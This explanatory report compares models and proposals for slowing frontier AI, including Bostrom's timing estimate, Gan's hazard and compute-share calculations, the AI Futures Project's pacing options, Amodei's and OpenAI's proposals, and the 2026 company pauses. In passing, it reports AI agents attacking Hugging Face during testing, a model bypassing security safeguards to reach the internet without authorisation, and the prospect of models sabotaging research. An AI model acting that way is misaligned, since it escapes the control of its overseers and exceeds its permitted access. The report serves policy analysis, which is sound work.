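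Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that their proof leaves the practical questions open. They do not say how fast is too fast, who should decide or how anyone would enforce the limit. Their model also has only one company, so it does not cover the case where a rival overtakes a company that obeys the limit.

### Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost to delay

These economic models measure the harm of delay mostly in lost output. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

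He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. That is the point at which the expected years balance, and Bostrom does not claim that governments should accept such a risk. The figure also depends heavily on how people value distant years, as the same comparison shows when it uses other assumptions from his paper.

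| Assumption | Risk below which launching now is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, every year counts equally | 97% |
| The same, but extra years gradually matter less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, but life becomes twice as good | 72% |
| Only 20 extra years of life, every year counts equally | 33% |

Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk, since the choice is rarely between now and never. The best delay is usually zero when the risk starts low and a single-digit number of years when it starts higher. It is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting barely lowers the risk.

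His preferred strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the full system, because they can then study it directly. The best pause at that point often lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development beforehand to reach that point sooner.

Bostrom also adds safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than any launch date fixed in advance, but only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

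### Objections to Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom's basic timing model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year, but most people who have 40 years left are very unlikely to die in the next year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, which is also Carlsmith's figure.

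If the AI risk is 20%, a year's delay at Bostrom's death rate lowers the average person's chance of living to see a good launch by about 2 percentage points, since 2.5% of people would die before a launch that has an 80% chance of going well. The safeguard then needs a 27% chance of arriving for the delay to break even. At the actual death rate, the delay lowers that chance by about 0.6 points, and the safeguard needs only a 15% chance of arriving. Correcting the death rate therefore favours longer pauses than Bostrom recommends, but not endless ones.

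The strategy of speeding up and then pausing also assumes that developers can safely study a finished system before they launch it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. If a much more capable system could break out in the same way, the most dangerous period might begin before the pause.

Other critics reject the person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people care about their parents as well as their children, which is a reason for less delay. He also said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. In the forum version of the paper, he explains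 that he left out the other main view, which holds that extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations.

On that view, a year's delay is tiny compared with losing the entire future, so *c* is close to zero and the safeguard needs only about a 9% chance of arriving. An earlier forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, estimated that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. This surprised its author, who thought that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still disagree about how long to wait.

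Bostrom says that his models do not imply any particular policy, because a real pause could go wrong in ways they leave out. It might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. A brief moratorium might also become a permanent ban.

### If the safeguard never comes

A government cannot observe that a safeguard will never come, but each year that passes without one is evidence that it never will. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that the safeguard is possible and that, if it is, each year of research has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance of success in the first year is then 25%. If that year fails, the chance that the safeguard is possible drops to one in three, and the chance of success in the second year is 17%. If the second year also fails, the chance of success in the third is 10%.

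If *d* and *e* are unchanged and a year's delay loses half a point, the break-even chance is about 14%. The government should therefore continue for two years and then stop waiting. If experts were certain that the safeguard is possible, a failed year would be no reason to give up. Before the measure starts, officials should write down whether they believe the safeguard may be impossible, because afterwards they will be tempted to keep saying that success is one year away.

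The government can then change the measure. When *q* is zero, the break-even rule becomes *e* > *c*, so only a measure that lowers the risk even without the safeguard can still be worth its cost. A halt that only buys time is not. Having technicians approve the hospital agent's changes could be worth its cost for decades, and so could Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox if it kept the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

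In Bostrom's simplest model, accepting the risk is the better choice unless it is above 97%, or 44% with discounting. Gans's model also supports going ahead with a trial, as long as people can withdraw the technology and the chance of harm is not too high. But both results depend on assumptions that someone has to check. A government that accepts a 20% risk on behalf of everyone alive would also need a better reason than the failure of its first plan.

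The remaining option is to give up the technology, at least in its most dangerous form. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's framework, this can happen without a separate decision, because the cap stops rising if the evidence stays bad. In Bostrom's timing model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research has almost stopped lowering it. People who give weight to future generations would give up the technology at a much lower level of risk. They would still have to keep checking whether the safeguard has become possible, because they lose more of the technology's benefits each year they go without it.

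The government should usually try changing the measure first, because this keeps some of the benefits and is still reversible. But if the hospital's monitor never works, the government should defend the rule that requires technicians as a permanent measure, and hospitals should include the technicians' salaries when they decide whether the agent is worth having.

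## Calculating how far danger and delay can both be capped

A government that slows AI development may want to promise the public that the danger will stay below a set level, and promise companies that the slowdown will last no longer than a set number of months, so that no foreign rival catches up. If the safeguard is late, the government has to break one of these promises and let either the danger or the delay exceed its limit.

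Gan calculates when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is, meaning how much a given amount of it lowers later danger. The regulator must be able to rule out very unproductive research. In his worked example, no policy keeps both promises if research achieves less than 57% of what he assumes. He has found a policy that keeps them if research achieves at least 69%, but it is an open question whether any policy does so between those figures.

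### The worked example

The example covers the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Its main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. A rival is about 12 months behind, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The limit applies to early milestones as well as the last, because a rival could overtake a company that fell behind early even if the company would have caught up later.

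Companies in the example use half their compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Their total compute doubles every six months.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. When the monthly hazard is low, it is close to the probability of catastrophe in a month. The example's ceiling of 0.0492 a month means a 4.8% chance. Because a hazard is a rate, it can exceed 1. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling just after month 13 and ends at 1.20 a month, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe if it stayed at that level for another month. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

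Few people would call a 4.8% monthly chance of catastrophe safe. Over thirty months at that ceiling, the total chance would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. A monthly ceiling is therefore a poor guide to the total danger unless the hazard stays well below it most of the time.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

State hazard comes from operating a model, so it grows with the time a company spends at each level of capability. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, so it depends on how far the company advances. In the hospital example, running the agent creates state hazard every day, and replacing it with a stronger version creates step hazard. Gan compares the two hazards to those of climbing near a summit, where a climber faces cold and thin air every day and can also fall on any stretch of the climb. Climbing more slowly adds days in thin air but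 doesn't change the distance.

Safety knowledge, *S*, lowers both kinds of hazard in the same proportion:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *v* is how fast capability grows. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard. In the example, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute adds 0.0861 to *S*, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%.

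If safety research added nothing to *S*, moving more slowly through every level would only increase the danger, because exposure to state hazard would last longer while step hazard stayed the same. Earlier work had reached similar conclusions. Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that some other catastrophe comes first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch rises proportionally faster than the chance of surviving other catastrophes until then falls.

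In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider technology as a whole. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress cannot raise the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. A society that stopped permanently at a level with any hazard would eventually suffer a catastrophe. For step hazard, they find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. For example, if each new experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments faster does not change the total risk. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

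Those results seriously challenge the assumption that slower is safer, but the 2024 version explains that they hold only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. If safety tools improve with calendar time, regardless of how fast other technology advances, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Gan's model falls between these cases, because safety knowledge grows with the months and compute that companies spend on safety research. A slowdown gives that knowledge time to grow but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

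### What a month of pause is worth

For a short pause, the trade-off comes down to three quantities:

- *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month of pause.
- *A* is the total hazard still ahead.
- *w* is the hazard of operating the current model for a month while waiting.

If the company afterwards follows the path it would have taken anyway, each month of pause lowers the total hazard by about

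*mA* − *w*.

At the start of the example, the hazard still ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% probability of catastrophe. The first month of pause is therefore worth

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

This lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. Waiting has almost no downside at this stage because the first model is not very dangerous.

The value falls over time and turns negative near month 16, when waiting starts to do more harm than the research does good. Most of the change comes from *w*. At month 16, about two thirds of the hazard is still ahead, so a month of research would save about 0.08. But the current model is by then more than 30 times as dangerous to operate as the first one was, so waiting a month with it also adds about 0.08.

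The date when a pause stops being useful also depends on how companies use the compute it frees. If they move that compute from capability research to safety research, safety knowledge grows about twice as fast, and a pause is useful until month 16.7. If they put all their compute into serving customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed, and a pause is useful only until month 14.8.

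Gan chooses a productivity of 0.0861 so that a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research and no growth in compute, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He takes the 40% from the AI Futures Project, which had judged that a system of outside risk assessments could reduce the danger to about that level, and he treats that system as a year's pause. He calls 0.0861 the fitted productivity and expresses all other productivities as a share of it.

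Under the formula, pausing early is best, whereas Amodei and Bostrom think researchers learn more from stronger models. Gan tests their argument with a 12-month pause in which companies move their research compute to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, pausing at once is still best. If only half of the early knowledge carries over to the final model, the best start is month 2, but the gain from waiting is negligible. If both are true, the best start is month 9, and the pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start.

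So even with both assumptions in its favour, waiting gains only about 3 points, far less than the pause itself gains. Bostrom could reply that a threefold rise is too small for the burst of progress he expects once the full system exists. But aiming for a late pause is risky if there is also a ceiling. With both assumptions and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, three times as high as the one in the example, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. A regulator that misjudged AI progress by three months could miss this window.

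### The limit no policy can beat

The feasibility limit follows from the danger of the final model. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it under the ceiling, companies need

*S* ≥ ln 57 ≈ 4.05,

which means halving the hazard almost six times.

The fastest way to learn is to put all compute into safety research, which is 20 times the usual amount. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because companies learn from models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Learning then becomes

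0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74

times as fast as usual. That adds 2.74 × 0.0861 ≈ 0.236 to *S* each month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.

The regulator has 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay, or 30 months in total. It can meet both caps only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value. A different schedule of pauses wouldn't lower this threshold, because the calculation already assigns all available resources to safety research for the whole period.

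If productivity could be as low as half the fitted value, the same formula shows that the regulator has to either raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month or extend the permitted delay from 12 months to more than 16. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated with no compute set aside for building the stronger models.

The 0.57 depends heavily on the assumption that the half of learning that needs compute speeds up with the square root of compute. That assumption is illustrative, so the figure deserves less confidence than the method. If that half instead sped up in direct proportion to compute, 20 times the compute would make it 20 times as fast, and the formula would put the limit at about 0.15 with the same ceiling. If extra compute did not speed up learning at all, the limit would be about 1.57, and the regulator could not keep both promises even at the fitted productivity.

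Many people also think AI is less dangerous than the example assumes. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. He reports that the limit stays at 0.57 with these lower figures, but that is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0037 a month for a 10% danger. If a regulator kept the original ceiling of 0.0492, the required productivity would be only about 0.21. Someone who thinks the danger is 10% and would accept the same monthly risk should therefore find the two promises much easier to combine.

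### Learning first, then repeating the path

To show that both promises can be kept in practice, Gan proposes a policy he calls learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, companies stop developing stronger models and put all their compute into safety research. They then resume development on exactly the schedule they would have followed without the pause, shifted one year later.

Growing compute makes the second phase possible. After a year, companies have four times as much, so research that once took half of their compute takes only an eighth. The other seven eighths can go to safety research while capability advances.

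This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the first year adds 1.96 to *S* and the next 18 months add 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The policy needs more than the 4.05 in the feasibility limit because that limit ignores step hazard. At the end of the path, step hazard is as large as state hazard, so companies have to halve the danger once more.

At this lowest workable productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full speed at the fitted productivity. The total is far below the upper bound guaranteed by the ceiling alone because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

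The drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates the loss at 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and also considers versions with smaller losses.

| Version | Productivity it needs | Risk at fitted productivity | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute goes to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | All |
| Safety research returns to 5% after the first year | 1.08 | 9%, and the ceiling fails | 4.7% | 51% |
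| Cheapest version that works at the fitted productivity | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

The version that takes the least service from customers pauses for 7.5 months and then leaves them about 39% of compute. A regulator that could rule out productivity below 1.00, rather than only below 0.69, would therefore preserve almost 9% of customers' five-year services. This is a good reason to pay researchers to measure productivity before anyone needs the policy.

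The 13% understates how severe the strictest version is, because AI services grow so fast in the model that the first two years account for only about 7% of their five-year value. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the strictest version would cost 43% instead of 13%. It would also require companies to switch off every service they sell, including any agents that hospitals already rely on. A company without customers would struggle to pay for new chips, yet the model assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months. The cheapest version is more believable, although it also cuts customers off for the first 7.5 months.

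In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan examines whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on the share of compute customers will receive once development is complete. If that share is above a certain threshold, it is better to take the extra compute only from customers. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too.

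### If safety research achieves nothing

A regulator may worry that safety research will prove useless. The table shows how many percentage points each of five rules would add to or subtract from the probability of catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed. All the rules except the safety floor use the full permitted year of delay.

| Rule | At the fitted productivity | If safety research achieves nothing |
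|---|---|---|
| Compute floors: capability research gets 7.7% of compute and safety research 25% | −58.6 | +5.4 |
| Year-long pause from month 1.5, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −4.9 |
| Year-long pause from month 10, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Lag on research models: companies do research with the model they had 21 months earlier | −6.8 | +16.8 |
| Safety floor: compute moves from customers to safety research, with no slowdown | −29.1 | 0 |

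Compute floors lengthen the period from 18 months to 30, so companies spend longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones. If they learn nothing in the extra time, the danger rises. A lag on research models is worse because it slows companies most when capability has recently grown fastest. That happens late in the period, when state hazard is highest.

A year's pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. Companies run only the weakest model while they wait, which adds 0.028 to the total hazard. Their compute grows fourfold during the pause, so they later pass through the dangerous levels faster and avoid 0.201 of hazard. The period ends only about five months later than it would without the pause. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the model they run while waiting is too dangerous for the pause to lower the probability,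 and a pause at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

This is a strange reason to pause, since the benefit comes from rushing through the most dangerous part. The benefit also depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. If very fast progress were disproportionately dangerous, the rush could add more risk than it removes, which is the usual worry about an overhang of unused compute.

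The last column is a poor reason to reject compute floors. Gan also compares ten versions of the safety technology, including some in which research is less productive or early knowledge fades. The floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points across all ten, and a pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. Even in the least productive version, research is a quarter as productive as in the fitted one. A regulator would prefer doing nothing to imposing the floors only if they thought safety research was likely to be almost worthless. The safety floor is also attractive because it achieves about half as much as the compute floors without causing any delay.

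### Whether to fix the danger or the dates

The rules in the table fix in advance how companies divide their compute or which models they may use for research. New models then arrive on the same dates however productive safety research is, so uncertainty about that productivity affects only the danger. A ceiling instead fixes the highest permitted hazard and delays development as long as necessary, so the uncertainty affects only the length of the delay.

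Gan compares this to the choice between prices and quantities that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. A regulator that taxes pollution fixes the price of each extra tonne but doesn't know how much companies will emit, while one that sets a quota fixes emissions but doesn't know what compliance will cost. In Weitzman's analysis, the better choice depends on whether a mistake about quantity or about cost would do more damage.

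For AI, a regulator should lean towards fixed dates if falling slightly further behind a rival would be disastrous, and towards a ceiling on hazard if slightly more hazard would be. In the example, both are dangerous, so a regulator might want to promise both fixed dates and a ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids the dilemma because it sets neither a final date nor a maximum hazard, but it would therefore reassure the public and the companies less.

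A ceiling on the hazard can also make catastrophe more likely. Suppose companies slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling and move the freed compute to safety research. At the fitted research productivity, this uses the full year of allowed delay and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 64.5%. At half that productivity, it takes 25 months, which breaks the one-year limit, and raises the probability by 6.6 points because companies spend so many extra months with a hazard just below the ceiling. This assumes that the full-speed danger is still 75%. If weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the same ceiling lowers the probability by 5.4 points but needs almost 33 months of delay.

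A cap on total hazard over the period would directly limit the probability of catastrophe. The deadline problem would remain, because companies would still need time to build the same kind of knowledge.

### Limits of the model

Learn-then-replay depends most on the assumption that knowledge gained from weak models keeps protecting strong ones. If only half of it carries over, the strictest version needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, so it would fail at the fitted value. MIRI's researchers doubt such carry-over and would probably consider even half too optimistic. If they are right, a year of study at the start would achieve very little, and no later increase in compute would make up for it.

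Gan also assumes that companies obey. In practice, a company might label capability research as safety research, and he acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart. The rival appears in the model only as a fixed limit of 12 months, so it cannot respond to the leaders slowing down, either by speeding up or by slowing down too. Gan addresses races between companies and agreements between countries in two further papers.

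In most of the calculations, the danger ends when AI surpasses top human experts, on the theory that such a system could help align its successors if people still controlled it. This is an optimistic assumption about the point many people fear most. In calculations where the danger continues past that point, compute floors and early pauses still lower the risk by similar amounts, and late delays become more useful because the knowledge they add protects people afterwards.

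Gan states that the example's numbers are judgements, not estimates. A regulator's decision would depend on them, although the proofs don't. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, revised in November, and does not appear to have been peer reviewed.

The regulator most needs to know the lowest productivity it cannot rule out, which is also the hardest number to obtain. Tests from 2026 are far from measuring it. The drop in serious flags from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's coding tasks would suggest that safety knowledge had grown faster than capability, but the rise in unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations would suggest the opposite. Neither test measures the chance of catastrophe or separates the effects of safety research from those of greater capability.

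## Measures that slow or stop development

Nobody can yet measure how productive safety research is, and most proposals for slowing AI don't require such a measurement. They restrict things an inspector can measure, such as how a company divides its compute or how old its research models are. At the end of November 2026, none of these proposals was law, and the only slowdowns were ones companies had imposed on themselves.

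### Four options for American companies

In August 2026, a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan uses, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper describes four ways the US government could pace domestic companies. It is tentative, and the group wrote it in less than a week. The group would start with the simplest option and work towards better ones that are harder to carry out.

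The simplest measure is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on running finished models for outside customers. An inspector would then only have to check whether any chips were doing something else. The pause would last until the government had rules under which training could resume.

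Companies could partly avoid this restriction by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models. A bigger drawback is that a company that uses all its compute to serve customers has none left for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety work but thinks an inspector would struggle to distinguish it from capability work. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed during a pause like this.

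The next option requires companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70% to serving customers and 25% to safety research. That leaves 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. Companies in Gan's example use half their compute for capability research, so the rule would cut that share from 50% to at most 5% while leaving them most of their income.

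To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish all code and results from the 25% of compute, unless an exception was approved in advance, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. The government would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

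Auditors inside the companies would check that compute recorded as customer service was actually used to serve customers. They would also have to watch for a company paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model and then buying the data back, or training on its customers' conversations.

The main objection to this option is that a company required to publish its experiments will hesitate to use its newest algorithms in them, and may end up studying systems that no longer matter. The AI Futures Project concedes this and is unsure how much secrecy to allow. It also considers letting the research stay private, in which case auditors would have to judge whether the research was genuine and how much it helped the company's own models.

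The rule has no condition for ending it. The government would regularly measure capabilities and adjust the shares. The AI Futures Project seems to still prefer this approach, since on 18 November it published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which it describes as a concrete proposal.

As an alternative to compute shares, policy could require that any model a company uses for AI research finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would also get each model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would slow companies most if AI research accelerates itself, so people who doubt that it will can accept the rule without giving up much.

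To enforce the lag, auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research, which is easy when the model is designing a training run but harder when it is fixing a bug in a data tool that both the training team and the billing team use. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Without the exceptions, companies might have to watch their newest models with monitors that were nine months out of date. The lag has no end date, though each model can be used for AI research once it is old enough.

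### A cap on the risk itself

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access to each company as an employee would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and might require each company to keep its average below 1% a month.

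The 1% is an illustration, and the group derives it from the forecast that Gan also uses. The cap is supposed to reduce the 75% danger of the 18 months at full speed to about 40%. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42, or about 42%.

However, a slowdown is meant to lengthen this period. Over 30 months the same cap would allow a total of about 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a cap of just under 0.6% a month.

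The group itself calls 1% enormously high. A risk of 1% a month is about one chance in 73,000 per hour, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration allows one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A risk cap allows a company to move faster if it makes its systems safer. This gives companies a reason to work on the safeguard, and the cap loosens without a new decision once the safeguard exists. Compute shares and the lag lack this advantage because they restrict careful and careless companies equally.

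But the scheme depends on the assessors' judgement, and they don't yet have an accepted method. METR's existing report on the companies' risks contains no numerical estimate. Companies will put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. Nobody could prove that an estimate was biased, whereas it is much easier to catch a government that ignores a breach of the compute shares.

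### When to begin

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. In August, its members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether to start immediately. In November, the project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

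Waiting for the milestone is risky because companies may have passed a more dangerous one by the time everyone agrees they have reached it, or the government may have changed its mind. The members therefore agree on starting a moderate trial immediately, ideally a safety share of 5% to 20%, so that officials and auditors can learn how to apply the stricter rules.

Fist and colleagues warn that, without preparation, a public backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

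### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Amodei's November proposals would apply only to frontier companies. One would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones. The company could still use the model for safety work during that time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* on the Spanish-language news site Diario TI.

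Inspectors would need to sort a model's work into research and other uses, as they would under the nine-month lag. They would also need a good definition of "much more capable", because otherwise a company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

Häggström supposes that a self-improving AI needs six more generations to become dangerous. Under the proposal, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 360 and 540 days, which is close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

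Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the waits are too short, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He thinks the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement, and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. His criticism may well be true of the 60 to 90 day wait alone, but it is less clear that it applies when the wait is combined with Amodei's other main proposal.

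Under that proposal, a regulator would block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He prefers such thresholds to limits on compute, and would let a qualified agency set them. Diario TI points out that he suggests no values for them. The block on a model would end when its safety had caught up, so the agency would have to measure safety as well as capability.

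Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think the plan would fail here. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will become, so judging models one at a time could give companies "a stamp of approval" for continuing dangerously. The objection is serious, but it applies equally to the risk cap that their own group called its ideal in August.

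Amodei calls his proposals an early outline of possible legislation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of them but doubts that Anthropic will support a law containing them. According to Common Dreams, he says that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. A regulator could hardly have enforced Amodei's thresholds under such a law. Amodei promises to make lobbying for his five principles one of his top priorities.

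OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests.

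For the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly require that people can still monitor what a model is doing. This requirement is hard for OpenAI to meet, because it found in its own tests that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did.

OpenAI's plan to limit how far AI can surpass people gives little detail on enforcement. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains, OpenAI relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from its internal code.

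### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for models it was preparing for release. It did so because of the Hugging Face attack and because early findings suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, stage attacks on its own systems and extend its monitoring.

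OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it first wanted to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, although The Indian Express still described it as on hold in mid-September.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This time the company stopped testing its strongest models as well as training them, so that it could improve its safety and security. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

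OpenAI's statement of 30 November mentions the pause but gives no end date. AISI has tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests at least some of the work has resumed. Without a published test of readiness, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI resumed because the safeguards were ready or because it was under pressure not to wait.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved and that more than 100 others will follow, including some who lead work on capabilities.

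The delay was still in effect at the end of November. Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if he and his colleagues are not satisfied with their progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic has not published an end date for its trial of a 14-day wait before new models help with capability research. That wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require.

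These pauses gave some protection, since a company that has repaired 18,000 security problems is harder to break into. They also show that companies can stop expensive training at short notice, which people had sometimes doubted. But the pauses were short, and the companies judged for themselves when they had done enough. OpenAI complains that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in that position has a reason to decide that its own safeguards are sufficient as early as it can.

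### Proposals for a halt

Some people want to stop development of the strongest systems, not just slow it. In 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, so the ban would cover every current frontier model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored, as would clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits by tracking chips and checking what they are used for.

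Limits on compute weaken over time because, as Carlsmith points out, better algorithms let developers build more capable AI with any compute that the agreement fails to control. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. This solves the problem in principle, but inspectors would then have to judge what scientists are working on, which is one of the extreme measures that Kapoor and Narayanan warn against.

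The halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", from July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a slowdown long enough to resemble a halt. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The measures are broadly similar to those for a domestic slowdown, but an international agreement could last for years or even decades. The group thinks the United States could gain only about a year by slowing down alone before China caught up.

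Plan A would make all AI research public, so that each side could see what the other was doing and neither would gain much from secret capability work. Governments would also refit data centres to run only finished models. The group thinks that if governments had not prepared, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. The main objection specific to such a long delay is that unused compute would accumulate and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the agreement collapsed. The group's proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction".

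The October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence is much simpler and has no legal force. A law based on it would have to ban some earlier activity, such as training above a certain size, because inspectors cannot detect superintelligence before it exists. The statement does not specify which activity to ban.

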